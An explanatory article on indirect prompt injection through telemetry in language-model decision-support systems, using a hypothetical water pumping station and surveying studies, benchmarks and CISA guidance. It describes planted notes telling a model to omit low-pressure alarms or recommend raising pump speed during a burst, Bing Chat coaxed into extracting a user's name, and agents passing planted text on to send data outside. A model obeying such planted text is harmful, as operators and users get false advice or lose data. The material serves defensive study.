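# Indirect prompt injection through sensor telemetry in decision-support systems that use language models

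## How sensor readings reach a language model, and what prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker plants text in data that the model will later process, without ever interacting with the model directly. The model then follows that text as an instruction or repeats it as fact. The best-known cases involve emails and web pages, but telemetry, the data that devices and software automatically report about their own state, can also carry planted text. This has begun to matter because companies now use language models to explain telemetry to the people who run networks, power stations and water systems.

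### Telemetry and decision support

In a review of 183 papers on language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements such as processor load or network delay. Logs record events, such as errors and user activity. Traces follow a single request through the services that handle it. Industrial plants also have alarms, which a controller raises when a reading crosses a limit.

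A large system can produce thousands of metrics every second, and its logs are semi-structured text in formats that vary by program. Older machine-learning tools needed engineers to extract useful features from that text by hand, and the tools often failed after a small change to the software. A language model can often process the raw text directly, which is much of its appeal here. The model is usually part of a decision-support system, which is software that summarises a situation or recommends an action to a person who makes the decision.

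Several such systems are on the market. In March 2026 Microsoft opened its Azure SRE Agent to all customers of its cloud service. The product correlates logs, metrics and traces, tests hypotheses about a fault and explains the likely cause. Microsoft claims to run more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and to have mitigated over 35,000 incidents with them, but it does not explain what it counts as mitigated. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a similar product the same month. In security monitoring, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) gives Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench as examples. It describes a common design in which the system fetches a batch of logs or alerts, passes them to a language model and asks it to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response.

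Heavy industry has moved more cautiously. Emerson (2025), an American maker of industrial control systems, announced a generative AI advisor for the control systems of power and water plants. Emerson (2026) added five "agents", due for release that autumn. One condenses the hundreds of alerts that can arrive at once during an alarm flood and recommends what to do. Emerson promises that the agents will act only with human approval. Emerson does not say what kind of model the agents use, so they may not all be language models.

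The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's power grid, began a pilot in 2025 that uses a language model. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the software searches past maintenance requests and operating procedures, answers operators' questions with references to the records it found, and leaves every decision to them. Maintenance requests are not sensor readings, but OATI, the supplier, describes the California ISO's outage system as a mixture of structured tables and unstructured text, and a lot of telemetry also mixes the two.

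How much harm a deceived model can do depends on what it is allowed to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) ranks operational systems by autonomy. At the lowest level, an assistant can only read and summarise. At successively higher levels, systems suggest queries and hypotheses, draft configuration changes, and finally make changes and check the results in a continuous loop. Systems above the lowest level tend to be agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as queries or commands, over several steps. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence that such systems work for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence that they work for making changes.

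### One record's route from the pump to the operator

A hypothetical pumping station sends drinking water into a town's main and reports a record with four fields once a minute.

| Field | What it can hold | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A number from 0 to 10 bar, in steps of 0.01 | The pressure sensor |
| Pump state | Running, stopped or fault | The pump's controller |
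| Device name | 64 characters | The engineer who installed the device |
| Technician's note | Free text | Whoever last serviced the pump |

The device packs these values into a message and sends it to a message broker, a program that receives messages from many devices and passes each one to the programs subscribed to it. One subscriber writes the record into a database. No language model has been involved so far, and the broker and database copy the technician's note as a string of characters without interpreting it.

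When a low-pressure alarm sounds, the operator asks the decision-support system what is going on. The system performs retrieval by querying the database for records likely to be relevant, perhaps the past hour's readings and any recent note about the pump. A program called a serialiser then turns the results into text, writing each field's name beside its value and putting punctuation between them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this punctuation delimiters. In the data that agents read, delimiters separate tool answers, the items within each answer, and the fields within each item.

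The serialised text becomes part of the context, which is all the text a language model receives before it answers. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the operator's question. The model uses the context to write a summary with a recommendation, which the operator reads before deciding what to do. An agent runs the model repeatedly. It may retrieve another hour of readings, add them to the same context, and continue until it has an answer, so a note in the first set of readings is still in the context when the model chooses its next query.

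In the database, the pressure column accepts only numbers, and only 1,001 values are permitted, so nobody can store a sentence there. The device name has room for a short sentence, and the note has room for a long one. Serialisation removes these useful differences between fields by turning all four values into characters in a longer text.

Security depends on who chose those characters. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns cloud storage logs, distinguishes the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that the client supplies. Whoever makes a request chooses the file name and the text identifying the requesting program, and the log records both word for word. Such fields are attacker-controlled, meaning that an outsider can choose their content. At the pumping station, the technician's note is the obvious candidate, and the device name is another if someone outside the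 utility can set it.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model breaks its context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. *ObliInjection* (2025) writes the input as *p = s ‖ x*, where *s* is the instruction, *x* is the data and ‖ means that they are joined end to end. The model computes each new token from *p* and the tokens it has already produced, and nothing in this procedure distinguishes *s* from *x*.

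Databases once had a comparable weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the database query language, into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a query that the database then runs. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's values so that the database never executes a value. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way because inside the model there is only the "next token". Developers can put the data between markers or label it as untrusted, but the model reads the label as more text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary.

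Instruction fine-tuning turns this shared format into a weakness. A model that only continued text would be of little use to a pump operator, so developers train it to carry out requests written in ordinary language. As IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains, this lets developers build applications by writing a system prompt instead of code. But the model also learns to act on sentences that look like requests, and a request in a technician's note looks much like one from the operator. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that larger models follow instructions better and are therefore easier to trick in this way. That concern was reasonable, but larger models are not always easier to trick, because developers can also train a model to give the system prompt priority over anything in the data. Choi and colleagues measured success rates of only 0.0% to 0.7% for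 planted instructions against the best agent defences they tried.

Researchers disagree about whether the weakness can be removed completely. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that convert instructions and data into the same kind of vectors (the lists of numbers on which a model computes) with no enforced separation. The claim covers only that design, which *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes by applying a fixed rotation to the vectors of all data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in instructions and in data. The modified models separated instructions from data better and resisted injection better on standard tests, with no loss of performance, but these results do not guarantee prevention. Experiments are still needed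 to establish how often attacks succeed in practice, because an impossibility proof does not measure this.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the hostile instruction. At the pumping station, this would require a dishonest operator or an intruder at the operator's keyboard.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places hostile text in data that the model later reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and doesn't need to be in contact with the agent when it runs. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Researchers first demonstrated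 the attack in 2023, on applications that read material such as web pages.

Hostile text is harder to avoid in telemetry than on the web. An assistant that finds a suspicious web page can often use another instead. *Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that hostile text in a log is part of the evidence the model has to analyse. A security team can hardly discard every record an attacker has touched, because those are the records it most needs to read.

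Authors differ on how much the term covers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses it only for planted instructions that the model follows. Choi and colleagues also include planted data that the model wrongly trusts. Their wider usage fits telemetry better, because someone who wants to mislead an operator has no particular need to give the model instructions.

### A planted instruction, a misleading explanation and a false measurement

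Suppose the town's water main has burst. Pressure at the example station has dropped from 4.20 to 1.10 bar, and the operator should close off the damaged section and send a crew. An attacker who wants the operator to do something else could try three different methods.

The attacker could plant an instruction in the technician's note, telling the summarising software to leave low-pressure alarms out of its report. If the model follows the instruction, the operator will read a reassuring summary even though the street is flooding.

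The attacker could plant a misleading explanation, which gives no order but offers a false cause and a harmful remedy. The note now states that a pressure sensor has read too low since its last calibration, and advises staff to reset the alarm and raise the pump speed. An operator who follows this advice drives more water out of the burst pipe. A model that repeats the advice is still following its instructions, because its task is to weigh the evidence in the record, including the note. An honest technician could have written the same note if the sensor really had been reading too low.

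The attacker could instead falsify the measurement itself, by tampering with the sensor or with the message on its way to the broker, so that the pressure field holds 4.20. This kind of attack predates language models and does not depend on them. The record contains no hostile text, but even a model that reasons perfectly will report a healthy station, as would an operator who could see only a dial.

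These attacks need different defences, although people often group them together. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the planted instruction, but not the misleading explanation or the false measurement. To expose the misleading explanation, the operator has to check it against an independent source, such as the calibration records. Detecting the false measurement requires a second sensor or a physical comparison, for instance between the pressure and the flow.

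Choi and colleagues describe a case that falls between these. They split the agent's data into a trusted part *T*, which the tool itself generates, and an untrusted part *U*, which outsiders can influence. With *I* for the instructions and *A* for the attacker's text, their definition of a successful planted instruction comes to this:

M(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ M(*I* ‖ *A*, *T*, *U*)

The model M answers almost as if the attacker's text had stood among its instructions. In what they call agent data injection, it answers almost as if that text had stood among the trusted data:

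M(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ M(*I*, *T* ‖ *A*, *U*)

At the pumping station, the model would mistake some words in the note for a reading from the pump's controller. This would have the same effect as a false measurement, although the attacker never went near the sensor. A misleading explanation fits neither description, because the model can correctly recognise it as a technician's note and still rely on it.

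### Attack success rate

Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted, but the definition of success varies between studies. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), an attack succeeds when the model responds to the planted instruction instead of treating it as data. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes the attacker's aim more narrowly, as getting a particular answer or one with the same meaning. *LogJack* (2026), a test of agents that read cloud logs, separately counts cases where the agent adopted the attacker's command word for word and cases where the planted text influenced it less directly.

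The choice of which responses to count can greatly change the reported rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials of the misleading note at the pumping station, the model repeats the harmful remedy exactly in 20, recommends a milder version of it in 30, and mentions it but warns against it in 10. From the same trials, an experimenter who counts only exact repetition would report a rate of 20%, one who also counts the milder advice would report 50%, and one who counts any mention of the remedy would report 60%.

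The kind of attack affects the reported success rate as much as the scoring does. The agent defences that kept the success rate of planted instructions below 1% in Choi and colleagues' tests let through up to 50% of agent data injection attacks. Either figure alone would badly mislead the reader if quoted as the success rate of prompt injection against these systems.

Small samples also add uncertainty. *LogJack* ran 160 trials for each model under each set of prompts and gave 95% confidence intervals. By that method, even zero successes in 160 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, which matters for a system that reads thousands of records a day.

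Laboratory rates also tend to assume that the hostile text has already reached the model, because many experiments put it straight into the context. At the pumping station, retrieval might never select the poisoned note. The rates normally measure what the model wrote or which command it issued. If the system only advises, the operator still has to act on the advice before any valve moves.

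## Where an attacker's text enters, and why network security lets it through

To get text into the model's prompt, an attacker has to write it in a field that a device or program records and the serialiser later copies. Some attackers can do this from anywhere on the internet, while others need to visit the site, work for a supplier or break into the network.

### Who can write in which field

The table lists four positions in order of how much access each requires, using the pumping station as an example. The station now also has a camera and a remote login page that logs every failed attempt.

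| Attacker's position | Access needed | What the attacker can write |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | An internet connection | The user name in a failed login |
| Visitor to the site | Physical access to the surroundings | Words in view of the camera, or a false pressure produced by tampering with the sensor's pipe |
| Compromised device, contractor or supplier | Control of something the utility already trusts | Any field the device fills in, the technician's note, or the text of a manual |
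| Intruder in the messaging network | A way to publish through the message broker or to alter messages in transit | Potentially all four fields, in the name of any device |

Outsiders can easily get text into security logs because security software is designed to record what strangers do. *Poisoning the Watchtower* assumes an attacker with no password, no access to the internal network and no way to change stored log entries. Such an attacker still chooses the web address in a request, the text that identifies the browser, the request body, the domain name in a lookup and the user name in a login attempt. A single request can carry both an attempted break-in and the text meant to disguise it. The attacker doesn't need to know the developer's prompt, only to suspect that a language model will read the log. Error reports offer a similar route. Hackread's *Agentjacking* covers a security firm's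 claim that one fake bug report could hijack an AI coding agent.

Text that reaches a log may not reach the model, because the programs that collect logs may shorten or rewrite fields. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive this process in a working security-log system. He then tested whether text planted in each field reached the agents and steered them. The published abstract gives no figures, so the number of surviving fields is unclear.

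An attacker who can put text in front of a camera doesn't need a network connection. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers robots whose perception software recognises written words and adds them to the list of observations that the model receives. The user's task instruction stays unchanged. The experimenters added the hostile text directly to the observation list, so their success rates are an upper bound for attacks with real signs, which a camera might misread. If a camera at the pumping station read a dial for the decision-support system, anyone able to hang a notice beside the dial could try the same attack.

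A compromised device is still the genuine device, so an attacker who controls it can send anything it could normally send. According to *IstGPT* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in industrial systems, most attacks on industrial control systems ultimately target sensors and actuators, the parts that measure and move things. The attacker it describes has access to the plant network or to the equipment itself, reads the values that a controller holds, shifts them and keeps writing the shifted values back.

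An attacker with this kind of access can also make two records of the same event disagree. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) tests the detection of what it calls split-view deception, in which the controller receives an abnormal value while the historian, the database of the plant's past readings, stores a harmless-looking one. The researchers built their cases from recordings of normal operation at SWaT, a water-treatment test plant. A language model that queried such a historian would find nothing wrong. Both papers deal with false measurements, but an attacker who controls a device could just as well change its name or any other text it sends.

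Suppliers and contractors may be able to plant text without tampering with any device. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines models that read existing industrial documents in order to write new ones. Planted text could make such a model ignore instructions, falsify information or break the required format, and later technical work may depend on what the model writes. The paper found no earlier literature that directly discussed injection into industrial documents, so the case for this risk from suppliers is based more on reasoning than on evidence.

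An intruder in the messaging network can be the most powerful attacker. Many connected devices use MQTT, a protocol for sending messages on named topics through a broker. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied a home network where three language-model agents used MQTT to coordinate control of lights and other devices. When the agents cooperated, all 100 commands the researchers audited carried complete details of the sender. But the broker also accepted every type of message the researchers then sent, including messages with no sender, messages with a false sender, copies of old commands, and messages sent directly to a safety-related topic.

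Zhan and colleagues showed that an intruder could put messages of their choice in front of an agent, but they excluded prompt injection from their study, so their result does not show how the agent would respond to hostile instructions. They also noticed, unexpectedly, that obviously forged messages led an agent to distrust the whole channel and refuse the operator's genuine commands until a person confirmed them by another route.

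Agents that read sensor messages already exist. Snyk's *iot-expert* (2026), an automated security audit, rated an add-on for AI agents as medium risk because the add-on reads messages from external MQTT brokers, including messages on temperature topics. Snyk warned of a possible attack route but did not demonstrate an attack.

### How much text a field can hold

The attacker's position determines which fields they can write in, and each field's format limits what they can write. A field with *N* possible values can carry log₂ *N* bits. The calculation below assumes the 95 printable ASCII characters and a 500-character limit for the technician's note.

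| Field | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pump state | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits |
| Pressure | 1,001 | log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits |
| Device name, 64 characters | 95⁶⁴ | 64 × log₂ 95 ≈ 420 bits |
| Technician's note, 500 characters | 95⁵⁰⁰ | 500 × log₂ 95 ≈ 3,285 bits |

A pressure reading can take about a thousand values, but each one can only express a pressure. The device name can hold about ten words, which is enough for a short instruction or a false diagnosis.

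An attacker who controlled the sensor could spread 420 bits over 43 readings, which would take 43 minutes at one reading a minute. But the model would still receive 43 pressures, and could decode them into a sentence only if it had the attacker's code and something led it to apply that code. The number of bits a field can carry is therefore only an upper limit on the danger. A field becomes useful for prompt injection when it can hold text that the model will process as words.

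A stricter format can close most of this channel. If the utility required every device name to be the letters PS followed by three digits, only 1,000 names would be possible, and a name would carry no more information than a pressure reading. Engineers could no longer put helpful descriptions in the name, but they could keep them in a separate register that the model doesn't read.

Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, tested such restrictions on commands sent from a model to a smart lamp, the opposite direction from telemetry. The lamp's functions were a brightness level from 0 to 100, a text label and a restart. Yang gave adversarial prompts to five models, including DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5-72B. In 153 of the 160 usable calls in the prompt-injection category, the models put the planted text in the label. In the other 7, they tried to restart the lamp. At least one attack goal involved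 the label, so the imbalance partly reflects the design of the test.

Limits on the label's length and permitted characters caught 118 of the 153 texts and missed 35. Yang had added these limits after an earlier run in which every label text got through. The paper is a single-author preprint on one simple device, but its results fit the calculation. A brightness level can't hold a sentence, and a free-text field needs strict limits to offer similar protection.

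### How text gets past typed fields

A numeric column keeps text out of that column only. The serialiser also uses other material, some of which may come from an attacker. If it labels the pressure with the device name, a sentence in that name will appear directly beside a trustworthy number. It may also add alarm descriptions or entries from the equipment register, which have their own formats.

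Strict validation can move hostile text into another record. In a badly designed system, the validator might reject a sentence in the pressure field but quote it in an error message. If the decision-support system then searches the error log to find out why readings are missing, the sentence reaches the model.

Free-text notes are harder to give up than free-text device names. Technicians use them to record things the other fields can't describe, such as an unusual noise from a pump or a temporary repair. Removing the notes field would remove the risk, but the utility would also lose evidence that the operator may need.

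The serialiser can also place outside text close to the developer's or user's request. In the simplest arrangement that *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested, the program wrote every log field as a name, an equals sign and a value. It then joined the results, including the attacker's words, and put them in the user's message, which normally carries the user's request.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces how text planted in a database led to an action. The researchers' system had three agents, all running GPT-5.2. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

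Each agent used CaMeL, which hides untrusted data from the part that plans actions. The database and coordinating agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary of the database records into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and added an email to the outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted request to the next. The test used job applications, not telemetry, but an industrial system could easily contain the same step. One agent might summarise an alarm and ask another to write a work order from the summary. If the summary includes the technician's note, the second agent would receive the note as part of its instructions.

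### The note's passage through the network controls

Suppose an attacker has taken over a maintenance contractor's laptop and uses it to enter the misleading note, which claims that the pressure sensor reads too low. The utility has all the usual controls, and each one works properly.

The pump's controller encrypts the record before sending it. Encryption stops anyone along the route from reading the record, and most modern forms also reveal any change to it. But the attacker's text is already in the record when the controller encrypts it, so the program at the other end decrypts that text exactly as the attacker wrote it.

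The broker authenticates the device by checking its secret key or certificate, which correctly confirms that the message came from this pump's controller. The check does not establish who typed the note or whether the note is true.

A digital signature covers a message's content as well as its sender, but it protects only against changes made after signing. The controller computes the signature from the message and a secret key, so changing a single character afterward would make the check fail. In this case, the hostile note was already in the message when the controller signed it, so the signature is valid.

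A firewall allows or blocks traffic mainly by address, port and protocol, so it lets through a telemetry record that an approved device sends to an approved broker over an approved protocol. Some firewalls also inspect the content for code that would attack the receiving software, but the attacker's text in this record is ordinary English.

An intrusion detection system compares traffic with known attacks or with normal behaviour at the site. Technicians write notes regularly and this one is of normal length, so it probably wouldn't stand out. The utility could add a filter for phrases that often appear in prompt injection, but David C advises caution with such filters because attacks can be reworded endlessly. A filter that looks for instructions would also miss a misleading explanation that contains none.

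Schema validation checks each field against its declared type and limits. It would reject a pressure of 40 bar or a pump state that isn't on the list. The schema declares the note as free text, so the validator accepts it.

A one-way gateway lets data leave the plant network but blocks anything coming in, so an intruder in the office network can't send commands to the pump. The hostile note gets through because it travels outwards. The model's bad advice can't return to the plant electronically, but an operator who reads it may still raise the pump speed.

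Finally, log-format sanitising replaces line breaks and control characters before the note enters a log. This stops an attacker from forging a second log entry or disrupting the program that displays the log. It may also make the serialiser's delimiters harder to imitate, but plain sentences on a single line pass through unchanged.

All eight controls worked as intended. They check a message's origin, route or format, not how its words will affect a language model. More advanced network equipment would not solve this, because an honest technician could have sent the same note.

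### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in two steps. The program first gives the database a template, such as a command to store one note for one pump, with a blank where the note belongs. The database parses the template and fixes the operation. It then copies the note into the blank purely as a value, so nothing in the note can change the operation.

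Storing the hostile note this way poses no risk to the pumping station's database. The problem starts when the serialiser retrieves the note for the model. A language model does not settle which operation to perform before it receives the data, so any part of the note can affect the answer.

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not give the same guarantee as a parameterised query. A database stores the technician's note the same way whatever it means, but a decision-support system has to interpret the note, because a summary that stayed the same whatever the technician wrote would be useless to the operator. The note has to be able to change the summary, and no general rule distinguishes a helpful change from a harmful one.

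CaMeL comes closer to a parameterised query because it fixes an agent's possible actions before outside data can influence them. This is a considerable improvement for an agent that sends emails or changes settings. But untrusted text can still affect the output of the model that processes it, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, so CaMeL offers less to an operator whose only protection is an accurate summary.

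David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so he thinks developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage.

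He mainly recommends constraining the system's actions with ordinary code, which does not depend on the model's judgement. He also endorses the rule that a model should have no more privileges than a person while it processes that person's text. A model reading a contractor's note could then do only what the contractor may do. If the remaining risk is too high for a particular use, he suggests that a language model may not be suitable for it.

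This rule is harder to apply to a system that only gives advice. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* describes indirect prompt injection as an authority mismatch, in which outside text influences a system that its source has no authority to direct. The contractor at the pumping station may have no authority to change the pump speed, but the operator may take the contractor's suggestion more seriously when it appears in the system's own summary. Removing the model's access to the pump does not remove this influence.

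David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, when SQL databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. The attacks became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave if companies add generative AI to most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

### What conventional security still achieves

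The misleading note was a difficult test for the utility, because the attacker had already taken over a trusted laptop. Conventional security can limit how many people are able to write such a note. If 300 people and devices can reach the message broker but only 12 technicians need to write notes, signed messages and permissions for each topic would reduce the possible authors from 300 to 12, plus anyone who steals a technician's account. The utility could also trace a false note to a particular account, which would help it investigate and might deter a dishonest contractor.

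The home network that Zhan and colleagues studied lacked these protections. They identify message signing, protection against replayed messages and topic permissions as the necessary controls, and they observed none of them in the open-source agent frameworks they used. These controls would stop an intruder with one stolen password from impersonating every device in the house. A compromised device could still send false readings, but only in its own name and on its own topics.

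Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. It works against the remote attacker in *IstGPT*, who needs access to the plant's local network before reaching a controller. It does not stop a person standing beside the equipment, but that person has to travel to the site and risk discovery, and can usually attack only one place at a time.

Range checks reject physically impossible readings and keep sentences out of numeric fields, so an attacker can only enter numbers there. They cannot detect a false pressure of 4.20 bar, because 4.20 is a normal value. *Think Fast* (2025) takes this approach further in a system that explains possible intrusions on networks of small devices. The system's prompt contains a snapshot of measurements, a description of the predicted attack and fixed instructions, all within a size limit. The paper argues that compact, normalised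 telemetry leaves less room for prompt injection. The capacity calculation supports this for measurements, as long as no free text enters with them.

Least privilege limits the harm when hostile text reaches the model. In Yang's experiment, prompts that tried to exceed their permissions led the models to make 138 calls to restart the lamp. A fixed check for permission to restart blocked all 138, as well as the 7 restart calls in the prompt-injection category, because it did not depend on how persuasive the prompt was. Two protocols without such permissions, including the widely used Model Context Protocol, let all 138 through.

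A similar restriction can apply to network connections. According to Forkast, a security firm released protective settings for coding agents after demonstrating the attack with fake bug reports. The settings block all outgoing connections by default except those to approved destinations, which prevents the agent from downloading the attacker's software or sending stolen data back. Forkast notes that this limits the damage but doesn't eliminate prompt injection.

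These measures suit an industrial plant better than a public website. Most of the plant's fields hold numbers, and only a few people can write to the rest. Anyone on the internet can write text into a website's logs, so its security team cannot restrict them to trusted authors, though it can reduce the privileges of the model that reads them.

### Official guidance for industrial plant

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance that covers accidental failures as well as attacks. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical processes. The partner agencies came from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

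According to the guidance, language models will probably be used mostly in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models will be used closer to the machinery. The guidance recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent access to the plant's network. For data that must cross into a business network, it suggests one-way transfer and an intermediate store that the owner can audit. It also calls for encryption, access controls and intrusion detection.

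The guidance lists prompt injection among the risks specific to AI, but the sections it refers readers to give general advice on secure development, integration and testing, with no separate countermeasure for prompt injection. Some of its other recommendations would still help. It advises owners to record the AI system's inputs and outputs, set limits for safe behaviour, and keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that owners ask that suppliers explain any AI in a product and let the operator turn certain AI features on or off.

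CISA is firmer about safety, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It says this is because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Following this advice would also prevent a planted note from directly causing a safety decision. For active control of equipment more generally, the guidance recommends keeping a person involved.

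The most useful advice against a misleading explanation is CISA's suggestion that operators be trained to check AI output against alternative sensors, including the human senses. At the pumping station, an operator could compare the pressure with the flow, or send someone to see whether the street is flooding. Either check could expose the false note without anyone having to determine whether an attack had misled the model.

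Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, one of CISA's partners, warns more broadly in *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; updated January 2025) that some risks may remain even after an organisation adopts every countermeasure. Some of these risks come from the characteristics of the models themselves and can't be removed without limiting what the models can do.

CISA advises owners to control who can view and modify plant data, which would reduce the number of people able to insert text. Its guidance does not distinguish between fields that hold numbers and fields that hold sentences. A utility could follow all of CISA's advice on networks and access and still pass the technician's note to the model with no indication of who wrote it.

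## Experiments on documents, web pages and tool results

In most experiments on indirect prompt injection, researchers plant hostile text in emails, web pages or tool results. These were among the first outside data that companies connected to language models, so researchers have studied them the longest. The experiments include little that resembles telemetry, but they show how to measure an attack and which conditions help it succeed.

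### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested it on a chat application they had built on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, with mock tools for searching the web, handling email and storing notes. They also tested it on Bing Chat, a Microsoft search assistant that ran on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

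Researchers attacked Bing Chat by hiding text in web pages stored on their own computer and opening the pages in a browser whose side panel let the assistant read them. The hidden text on one page told the assistant to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but not what to say. A researcher, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered and asked what the user did for a living. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name.

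Other pages led Bing Chat to promote a fake gift card, leave the New York Times out of its answers and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In the researchers' own application, a planted email made the model forward the hostile text to everyone in the user's address book. Another planted text made the model save part of the text in long-term memory, and the saved part took effect again in a later session when the user asked the model to read its notes.

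In the demonstration closest to decision support, Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly. They warned that the same attack could affect software that helps people make medical, financial or legal decisions.

The researchers did not measure how often their attacks succeeded. They argued that a success rate is hard to define for a conversation because the outcome depends on what the user asks and on whether the manipulation survives follow-up questions. They ran no user studies, so they could not tell whether people would believe the false answers. They also put no hostile pages on public websites, which was responsible but left open whether a search would have found them. They reported that the planted text often worked at the first attempt, but that the attack on Copilot became much less effective inside larger programs.

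### How a benchmark builds a trial

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. Benchmarks for indirect prompt injection pair a user's task with an attacker's task and place the attacker's task in data that the model has to read.

The simplest design gives the model no tools, so it can only write a reply. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BIPIA, in which the model answers questions about emails, news articles, tables or computer code, or summarises an article. The researchers insert an instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the material. For tables, combining 100 examples, 75 planted instructions and 3 positions gives 22,500 test prompts. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, describes BIPIA's planted sentences as plain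 commands, some of which ask for an altered answer. The researchers score the replies with fixed rules, automatic language detection and a second language model.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests only how an agent responds to a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. Each trial begins after the agent has called the right tool for the user's request, for instance to fetch reviews of a dentist. The instruction fills one of the result's usual fields. The researchers combined 17 user tasks with 62 attacker tasks to make 1,054 cases. Of the attacker tasks, 30 do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door. The other 32 steal data, and count as successful only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

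AgentDojo lets the agent run from start to finish. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with emails, bookings and balances that change as the agent calls its tools. They paired every user task with every attacker task in the same setting:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

For each task they also wrote a short program that checks the simulated records afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved. If a language model had done this scoring, the planted text might have hijacked it too.

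AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that refused every request would have the best possible attack success rate, zero, and only the two utility scores would show that it was useless.

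*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also give the agent each of the attacker's tasks openly, as if the user had asked for it, to check whether the agent can do it. If the agent fails, its failure to carry out the planted version is not evidence that it resists injection.

### What the original tests found

GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 31% of BIPIA's cases, the highest rate among the 25 models that Yi and colleagues tested. The average across models was 12%. GPT-4's rate was 15% on questions about emails, 35% on questions about tables and 39% on summaries. The researchers suggest that the rate was highest for summaries because the prompt had no user question after the document, so the planted instruction could be the last request the model read. Across the models, planted instructions generally worked best at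 the end of the material.

Yi and colleagues also found that planted text meant to change the answer to the user's question succeeded more often than text meant to make the model do something unrelated. This may be because the first kind does not conflict with the user's task. The result is worrying for decision support, where an attacker usually wants the operator's question to get a wrong answer.

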